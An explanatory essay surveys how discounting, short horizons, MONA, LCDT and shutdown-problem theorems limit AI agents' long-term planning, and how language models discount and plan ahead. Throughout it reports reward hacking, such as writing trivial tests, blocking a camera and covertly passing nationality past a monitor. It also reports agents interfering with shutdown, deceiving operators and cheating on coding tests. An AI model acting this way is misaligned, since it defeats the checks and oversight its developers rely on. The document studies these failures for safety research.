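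Confining the agent to the room matters as much as giving it a short objective. An agent with the same objective and an internet connection could benefit from seizing power early in a long episode and using it before the episode ends.

The agent starts with a huge collection of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and these episodes become rarer as the agent has less left to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that if the true model is in the collection, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

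To be safe, the agent must also believe that the outside world can't affect its current rewards. Suppose one model predicts the number the operator types, and another predicts the number stored in the computer's memory. If the two numbers have always matched, past evidence can't show which model is right. An agent that believes the second model might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number.

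To discourage models in which current rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room, the design penalizes the memory a model needs to predict events within an episode. A model with ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight to about a thousandth. The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true model. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

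This guarantee covers only the agent's eventual behavior, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous plan while the agent is still learning. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is also slight. It comes from a public leaderboard, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments.

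The operator still has to judge the agent's answers, and the agent earns reward for a convincing answer even if it is wrong. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think people could fix this by trial and error, because a deceptive answer from an agent with no outside goals would not be dangerous. That seems too optimistic if the operator acts on a wrong answer after leaving the room.

### Short-sighted training with a farsighted overseer

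*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a short objective to agents that developers can actually train. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. No single action in the series would be enough to earn that reward.

The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

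immediate reward + overseer's approval

and gives no weight to anything later, so its training objective has γ = 0. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

This sum has the same form as one step of planning with a leaf value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns that value from the rewards that follow, whereas in MONA the overseer has to predict it without seeing what the action leads to.

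At the foot of the hill, an overseer who thinks the climb is worthwhile might give the first step an approval of 9.6. The agent would then climb, even with γ = 0. Suppose a third path leads, four steps later, to a sensor that the agent can trick into recording a reward of 50. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0.99 values the first step on that path at 48, so the agent learns to take it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in going that way gives no approval, so the agent doesn't learn to go there, even if the overseer never finds out about the sensor.

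Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's. If the approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy, the agent's policy is also the best possible.

### Three tests of MONA

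In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered very little, and a larger one for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

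In the second test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass on the nationality without mentioning it. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

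The third test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes the released results for agents with neural networks. In those results, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this reward hack 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

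Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent in Camera Dropbox optimize over more steps before relying on approval. Reward hacking became more common as this horizon grew. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With moderate noise, some horizons let the agent do the task well without reward hacking.

A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, though. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, an agent that optimizes one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that optimizes two steps ahead gets −91. An agent with a short horizon can also accidentally take the first step of a longer reward hack, if that step gives a high reward on its own. For these reasons, the paper doesn't claim that a short horizon guarantees safety.

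### Where approval can fail

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on an action's actual consequences. One variant of the loan test used approval based on the decisions of a frozen copy of a model. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, because this led the frozen model to make decisions that earned more approval. At the extreme, if an overseer watches the whole episode and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

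The method also can't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. In the programming test, for example, the model could write code that lists the expected answers. A step might be one reply in a conversation or a single web request, and designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. An objective with γ = 0 doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do in one step.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it.

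In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed the benefits for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents now often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. This strengthens the case for addressing reward hacking, but some of the cheating MIRI describes, such as writing the expected answers into the code, can take a single step, so a short horizon may not prevent it.

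A milder form of MONA is already common. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, points out that developers typically train chatbots on people's ratings of individual responses, which is also short-sighted optimization of human approval.

Most developers would have to train a model to provide the approval, since people can't judge every step. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to the hack. The best agent never hacked, but completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent this incapable has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would keep a competent agent safe.

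### Patience and the shutdown button

An agent could also discount later rewards heavily, with a low γ, rather than ignore everything after a certain step. It would then have less to gain by resisting shutdown. Thornley (2024) shows in *The shutdown problem* that even a little patience can give an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, and that a more patient agent will give up more to do so.

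Thornley's first theorem covers situations where interfering costs the agent nothing. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop people from pressing the button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get them to press it. The third theorem adds costs. It describes each possible future by the utility the agent gets at each step, meaning how far it achieves its goals, and makes these assumptions:

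- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Only the utility at each step and the time of any shutdown matter to it.
- For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent (completeness).
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- In at least some cases, it would give up utility at one step for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a gain at one step that caused a large enough loss later (patience).

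The case of a patient agent shows why the theorem holds. Because its preferences are complete, the agent must like one of two futures at least as much as the other, where in one it keeps running and the other is identical until it shuts down.

Suppose an agent likes a future in which it keeps running at least as much as shutdown. If the agent is patient, it likes another future even more, in which it keeps running, gives up some utility early and gets more later. By transitivity, it prefers that future to shutdown, so it would accept the early loss to stay on. Now suppose it likes shutdown at least as much as the original future. There is a worse future in which it keeps running, gets a little extra utility early and loses much more later. It prefers shutdown to that future, so it would give up the extra utility to shut down.

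Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown before the next step. With a discount factor of γ, it would give up as many as 101γ facts, which is about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.1. If it expected to discover 101 facts at every later step, the maximum would be 101γ/(1 − γ), which is 909 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.99.

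Thornley thinks training impatient agents is a promising idea, but notes that less patient agents are generally less useful. The approach works only if interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. A more capable agent may find ways to interfere that require giving up less, so a γ low enough for one system may be too high for its successor.

Breaking one of the other assumptions might also work. Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness, so that they can lack a preference between two futures without being indifferent between them. Limited lookahead is less promising. The first theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and Thornley doubts that an agent with less foresight would be useful.

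An agent that would give up something to control its shutdown button might still not cause great harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether Thornley's first theorem supports the stronger claim that the difficulty it identifies would be catastrophic.

### Steps and seconds

A discount factor applies to each step, so the horizon in clock time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.99, the mean horizon is 100 steps, which is about four days for an agent that acts once an hour and ten seconds for one that acts ten times a second. Thornley remarks that an agent with no patience would seem to us to be "flailing wildly", since each action would serve only the next moment.

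To make a fast agent useful, its designers might instead discount rewards by clock time, so that a reward loses, for example, half its weight for every hour of delay. The table shows the γ this requires at different speeds, and how much weight a reward keeps after 100 steps.

| Speed | Time for 100 steps | γ per step | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action an hour | 100 hours | 0.5 | Almost none |
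| One action a minute | 100 minutes | 0.9885 | 31% |
| One action a second | 100 seconds | 0.99981 | 98% |
| Ten actions a second | 10 seconds | 0.99998 | 99.8% |

Spending 100 steps gaining power to double all later rewards is worthwhile only if a reward 100 steps away keeps more than half its weight. With this hourly discounting, only the two faster agents would do it. Discounting that seems severe to a person can therefore have almost no effect on a fast agent's plans.

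Acting quickly helps an agent only if it can also complete the plan quickly. If the plan depends on a bank transfer or delivery that takes a week, the agent can't finish sooner by acting faster, and with hourly discounting it would give the reward almost no weight.

The amount of time a fixed lookahead depth covers depends on the agent's speed in the same way. An agent with k = 100 looks 100 minutes ahead if it acts once a minute, but only ten seconds ahead if it acts ten times a second.

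### Restricting agents that plan for the long term

Michael Cohen, who helped design the boxed agent, later proposed a legal restriction with four co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems designed to make plans and to prefer the plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. The paper also calls for mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such systems.

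They argue that these agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests probably wouldn't reveal this incentive. An agent that plans past the end of a test may behave well so that people will release it. An agent has no such reason if it cares only about its score on the test or can't see beyond the test.

The definition requires both patience and foresight. Of the four agents at the foot of the hill, only the one with γ = 0.99 and k = 10 clearly meets it. The boxed agent probably wouldn't meet it, however well it planned, because it cares only about the current episode.

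A regulator could not identify long-term planners just by measuring how far they search, since learned leaf values can make up for a shallow search and a network may look ahead internally. An agent can also rely on another system's foresight. For example, the patient agent with k = 2 will climb the hill if it learns from a navigation service what is at the top. A rule that limited each system's lookahead separately would miss a patient agent of this kind.

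Controls on resources avoid part of this problem, because a regulator can apply them before anyone builds the agent or tests how it plans. They would still need a threshold for "sufficiently capable" that accounts for the tools and other systems the agent can use. *Position* (2025) argues instead for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences might be easier to observe than a system's planning, but a single instruction to another agent could start a long one.

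### Leaving some consequences out

A time limit is a crude way to prevent harmful plans, because harmful consequences may come soon and useful ones may come late. For example, a news service may use software to predict which articles people will click on. The software can become more accurate by learning what readers like, or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. The designers want only the first method, no matter how quickly either one works.

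Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, calls this kind of selective optimization *partial agency*. A partial agent pursues its goal through some effects of its actions and ignores others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has studied partial agency as a possible basis for safe systems.

In 2021, Hubinger and Adam Shimi proposed a decision theory called LCDT that specifies which effects an agent should ignore. An LCDT agent assumes that the action it is considering can't affect the decisions of any other agent, including its own future self. It still predicts what they will do, but its predictions are the same for every action it considers. It therefore sees nothing to gain by deceiving someone, since it doesn't expect the deception to change what that person does.

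Suppose an agent can pay 1 to send a misleading message that will persuade someone to give it 10 on the next step. It can also pay 1 to start a machine that will deliver 10 twenty steps later, without anyone making further decisions. The table shows the value that three agents assign to each option, compared with doing nothing.

| Agent | Misleading message | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, k = 100 | 4 | About −1 |
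| γ = 1, k = 1, leaf value of zero | 9 | −1 |
| LCDT with γ = 1, k = 100 | −1 | 9 |

Both short-sighted agents send the message and ignore the machine, while the LCDT agent does the reverse. The LCDT agent gives later rewards full weight and plans far ahead, so neither a low γ nor a low k can explain its choice.

MONA also excludes some consequences, but it selects them by when they occur. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current approval, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. LCDT would remove that incentive too.

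An LCDT agent needs a reliable way to recognize other agents in its model of the world. If it treated a company or another AI system as an ordinary object, it could plan to manipulate it. The agent also acts on the false belief that people don't respond to what it does. This could make it less useful, and it might harm people by failing to anticipate their reactions.

### When a myopic objective produces a farsighted agent

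All these proposals assume that training produces an agent with the intended limits. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail even in a very simple game. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
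|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 on the next step. An agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if γ is below 0.5. When the researchers trained agents with γ = 0 by an ordinary method, the agents almost always learned to defect.

Adding population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the results. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better over time and so were copied more often.

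The agents cooperated even when the replacements happened after every step, which left no time for an action to bring a reward later. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be higher, which leads the selection process to favor it.

A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even though it uses no population. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) with the reward for defecting after defection (−0.5).

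In the population experiments, each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. The agents had no patience and no lookahead, yet they acted as if they cared about the next step. A developer who trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the best long-term results might create the same kind of selection without intending to.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, though it remained as high as 20 percent in some small populations. Swapping agents didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the software more accurate but had also changed readers' interests faster and further.

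A capable model might also care about the future for reasons of its own. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes consider how their behavior will affect later versions, which some models call their future selves. A model that reasons this way might try to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could lead it to protect bad goals.

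An objective that scores only the current episode gives a model no reward for influencing later versions of itself, but doesn't prevent it from trying. A model that aimed to influence them could even do so through training, by choosing actions that training would reinforce.

Krueger's agents acted farsightedly because of how training selected them, whereas a model that reasons about its successors considers the future explicitly. Training with MONA might not prevent such reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. A model may still do it if developers give the model a character with its own aims.

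### How low γ and low k would fare as capability grows

Suppose one agent has a low discount factor γ and a long lookahead k, another has a high γ and a short k, and both become more capable while γ and k stay fixed.

| Change | Low γ, high k | High γ, low k |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimates of distant rewards | Still gives them little weight | Starts to act on them |
| Access to an outside planner | Ignores advice about distant rewards | Follows the advice |
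| Quicker ways to gain power | May start to seek it | May start to seek it |

The first two changes suggest that a low γ would be a more durable limit than a small k. The patient agent with k = 2 would gain 8.6 from learning what is at the summit, because it would give up a reward of 1 for a climb it values at 9.6. It therefore has a reason to look for ways around its limit. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 would gain nothing from learning this, and it has no reason to make itself more patient, because a geometric discounter keeps to its plans.

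Neither discounting nor limited lookahead protects well against an agent that can gain power quickly. Suppose again that gaining power brings no reward at first and then doubles the agent's reward per step. With γ = 0.95, the agent benefits only if it can gain the power in 13 steps or fewer. An undiscounted planner that counts only the next k = 27 rewards has the same cutoff. If both agents become capable enough to gain power in ten steps instead of a hundred, they have a reason to seek it, even though γ and k haven't changed.

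These arguments are about idealized agents, and they assume that the agent has the intended γ. The experiments on hidden incentives show that setting γ = 0 in training doesn't ensure this. There is better evidence that a limit on explicit search can become ineffective, since the chess network that reached a grandmaster-level rating without search had learned values that replaced much of that search.

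The MONA experiments don't settle how the two limits compare. In Camera Dropbox, a single setting controlled both how many future rewards counted and how many steps the agent's calculation covered, so the results can't show which of the two prevented the reward hack. The two language-model tests had only two steps per episode. To compare the limits directly, researchers would have to vary the discount factor γ and the lookahead depth k separately in a capable agent, then give it better value estimates or an outside planner and see which limit still constrained it.

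## Discounting in the training and stated preferences of language models

Each agent on the hill had a single discount factor, which applied to every choice it made. For a language model, "discounting" can refer to three things: the γ that developers may use in the training algorithm, how much weight the trained model gives later outcomes when it acts, and any time preference it expresses when asked whether it would rather have $50 today or $80 next month. Training with a given γ doesn't store that number in the model, and an answer about money may not describe how the model behaves on a task.

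### Pretraining has no γ

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Every token counts equally, which may look like γ = 1. But a discount factor weights the later results of an action, and a prediction in pretraining doesn't affect the text that follows. If the model predicts "dog" and the text has "cat", its next prediction starts from "cat". It can't gain by predicting badly now to make later text easier to predict.

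Pretraining can still teach a model about time preferences, because people write about saving, borrowing and putting things off. The model learns to continue text by both patient and impatient people.

### One reward at the end

Developers can use a discount factor when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. Each token the model writes is an action, and the state is the text so far. When the model finishes its answer, a program might give it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

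The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for this kind of training set γ = 1. An answer always ends, so its return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1 and a single final reward, the expected return at any token is the chance that the answer will be correct. *TPPO* (2026) uses this to judge individual tokens. If writing a token raises the chance of success from 40 to 55 percent, the token's advantage over the model's average choice is 0.15.

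With γ below 1, a correct answer that takes n tokens is worth γⁿ, so shorter correct answers are worth more. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) uses this to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. Suppose a model can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90 percent of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 80 percent of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the long answer is worth 0.81 on average and the short one 0.78. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.33 and 0.65, so training favors the less accurate answer. The two are worth the same at a γ of about 0.99985.

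Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers on average, which is another case of Blackwell optimality. In their experiments, they discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens, so the model had no incentive to shorten its final answer. Responses to math problems became substantially shorter, while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. The discount acts as a small penalty on each token, so it teaches the model to be brief but doesn't directly affect how the model weighs events next year.

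### Tokens and turns

In each turn, a language-model agent writes a response, which may run a program or search the web, and then receives the result. Designers can count either each token or each turn as one step. Counting tokens is more common, but *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats the agent's entire response as a single action.

The same γ has very different effects in the two cases. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens in each of 10 turns and gets a reward of 1 at the end. The table shows the reward's weight at the start.

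| γ | Discounted over 10 turns | Discounted over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.00004 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | Practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | Practically 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the reward keeps 90 percent of its weight if each turn counts as a step, but only about 1/23,000 of its weight if each token does. A discount factor of about 0.9999 per token would match 0.99 per turn, but only while responses averaged 100 tokens.

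Several methods use two discount factors so that a designer can discount later turns without penalizing long responses. *VAGEN* (2025) and *VETTA* (2026) use one for turns and one for tokens, while *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses one for steps within a turn and one for the step to the next turn.

Another setting, λ (lambda), is easy to confuse with γ, but it doesn't make later rewards worth less. Many training methods estimate the value of the text after every token and credit earlier tokens when the estimate rises. With γ = 1, a rise j tokens later has a weight of λʲ, so at λ = 0.95, a rise 100 tokens later has less than 1 percent of its full weight. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this decay applies at every token the agent writes and continues from one turn to the next. Even so, if the value estimates were perfect, every λ would give each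 token the right credit on average. A lower λ makes training less noisy but more dependent on those estimates.

### A low γ for writing GPU code

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used an unusually low γ to train a model that writes programs for GPUs. The model writes a program, learns whether it works and how fast it runs, then revises it. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version.

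The researchers first considered two simpler rewards. Giving each turn only its own score left early, weak programs without credit even when they led to fast ones. Giving every turn the best score in the sequence ignored what each turn had contributed. They therefore rewarded each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. If three programs in a row score 0, 0.8 and 1.8, the first turn's reward is the sum of the discounted 0.8 and the discounted 1.8.

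| Turn | Own score only | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Best score for every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With γ = 0.4, the failed first attempt gets some credit and the fast program gets the most. With γ = 0.8, the slow second program gets more credit than the fast one.

Baronio and colleagues tested γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and also tried replacing the sum with the highest discounted score. The sum with γ = 0.4, which they used to train the final model, gave the best results over eight turns, though the highest score with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. The final model's best programs ran at 1.10 times the standard speed on average, compared with 0.53 before training and 0.85 for a model trained on single turns. The comparison with the single-turn model measures the benefit of training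 over several turns, and the low γ is only one part of that method.

A higher γ worked better in *Back to the Definition* (2026), which trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 raised the score from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop. These agents probably did better with a higher γ because they depended on a reward at the end, and a low γ leaves little of it for the early steps. The GPU programmer got a score on every turn, so it had something to learn from even at γ = 0.4.

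### What the trained model values

Training with a low γ didn't make the GPU-programming model act impatiently. The version trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 wrote worse programs on the first turn than the alternatives, but it made the best use of later turns. The researchers judged each sequence by its fastest program, whichever turn it came from. Their γ was therefore a learning aid, like the planning γ that Jiang and colleagues lowered when an agent had little data.

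A γ of 1 gives full weight to every reward within a task but doesn't apply to events after the task ends, so it doesn't train a model to care about the distant future. In some tasks, γ doesn't affect which behavior is best. For example, if every attempt takes the same number of steps and brings a reward only at the end, γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 rank all policies identically. Selection can also favor behavior that the discounted return doesn't, as it did when Krueger's agents learned to cooperate at γ = 0.

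To learn how a model weighs later outcomes, researchers need to watch it make choices that have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They were choosing what work to do, not when to receive a reward, so this result doesn't measure discounting.

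### Asking models about money

Most studies of time preference in language models use hypothetical payments. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, the model gives money after that delay half the weight of money now.

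GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a geometric one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general capability, though the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. *Utility Engineering* concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone can't show this. For example, with t in months, hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) stay below geometric weights of 0.99ᵗ for more than fifty years. A patient agent that forecasts poorly can also produce a hyperbolic curve.

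Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven recent models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The questionnaire estimates a number k, unrelated to lookahead depth, by assuming that a payment t days away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt). The models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, which makes $100 in a year worth between $90 and $31 today. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found values below 0.005 and compared them with about 0.013 for people, which makes $100 in a year worth $17 today.

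*LLM economicus?* (2024) found the reverse, that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. Both the models and the questions have changed since then, so it isn't clear which explains the difference.

A low k may also reflect financial knowledge. A k of 0.0003 per day corresponds to simple interest of about 11 percent a year, so a model that compared each offer with the cost of a loan could give similar answers without any time preference of its own.

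### How easily the answers change

Ozer and Nti repeated the questionnaire after telling the models they were under pressure. In a fresh conversation, this raised k by a factor of 2.8 on average, although three of the seven models didn't change. When the models read the same sentence after answering once, k rose by a factor of 12.6. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. In an earlier trial, one model chose the later payment on all 27 items, then switched to the immediate payment on 21 of them after the follow-up.

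Other changes to the prompt can also affect how patient a model's choices are. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

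Some models' answers don't express a consistent preference. A model that discounts should be more willing to wait when the later payment is larger or the delay is shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't follow this pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time. Their main model, a small Qwen model, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending largely on which option was presented first. A researcher who only counted choices of the later payment would have mistaken these errors for patience. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose the payment that met the deadline at least 95 percent of the time.

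*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, without treating the results as evidence that the system has stable preferences.

### From answers to actions

No study seems to have measured a model's stated discounting and then checked whether it predicts choices between earlier and later rewards in a long task. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, come closest. They compared a model's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers, then added the difference to its activity while it answered new questions. Without steering, a later payment had to be on average 2.67 times as large as an earlier one for the model to accept the wait, across delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong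 steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12.

The same steering affected the model's trip planning. Moderate steering toward the long term increased the share of commonsense checks that its itineraries passed, while steering toward the short term reduced it. Very strong steering toward the long term also made the plans worse. The effect may not come from patience, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, and writing an itinerary didn't require the model to give up anything now for a later reward.

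*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which studies choices under uncertainty, found that preferences estimated from a model's choices described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring how a model will act from the preferences it states.

Ozer and Nti asked models whether they would take improper shortcuts at work, then gave them short coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical cases. The two Claude models never cheated on the coding tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. When the researchers added a sentence saying the instructions took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated. If stated patience predicts behavior as poorly,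 two models with the same k could behave quite differently in a long task.

Stated preferences don't reveal the training γ either. Adding one sentence to a conversation can make k several times larger, while the training γ stays the same. Also, k applies to days in an imagined offer, while γ applies to tokens or turns in a training task. If a developer discounted every reasoning token and also rewarded the model for advising people to save, the model would learn to keep its reasoning short and still recommend waiting ten years for a larger sum.

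## How far ahead language-model agents plan

A language model may prepare for later words while it is still producing the current one, and an agent built on the model may compare future actions, either in written reasoning or with a separate search program. Neither the model's stated preferences nor the γ used in its training shows how far ahead it works out the consequences of what it does.

### Preparing for later words

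A language model writes one token at a time, but it can use its internal activity from earlier tokens when it produces later ones. It could therefore compute something at one token that becomes useful only several words later. Pretraining could encourage this, because the loss gives every later token full weight.

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two reasons why a model's activity at one token might reveal something about later tokens. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes information that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

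"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models do "pre-caching", which means computing information at one token that is useful only for predicting later ones. The alternative is that the information a model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later tokens. Training normally adjusts how a model processes each token to improve its predictions of all the tokens that follow. The paper compares this with "myopic training", which adjusts the processing of each token only to improve the prediction of the next one. A model that depends on pre-caching should predict much worse after myopic training. The results suggested that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, does little pre-caching on ordinary text, and that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

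*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a later study of Gemma 2, also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The researchers predicted upcoming tokens from the model's activity at the current one. Features with the strongest signs of pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly helped predict the next token. So predicting a later token from a model's activity isn't enough to show that the model is planning.

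### Choosing the rhyme first

Rhyming verse gives a clearer test, because the earlier words in a line have to lead to the rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already processing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and it wrote the second line to lead to "rabbit".

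*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of whether the word a model planned for the end of a line affected the rest of the line. Researchers altered the model's activity at the line break, before it wrote the line. When they suppressed the planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The words before the ending changed too, so the model must have been choosing them to lead up to the last word.

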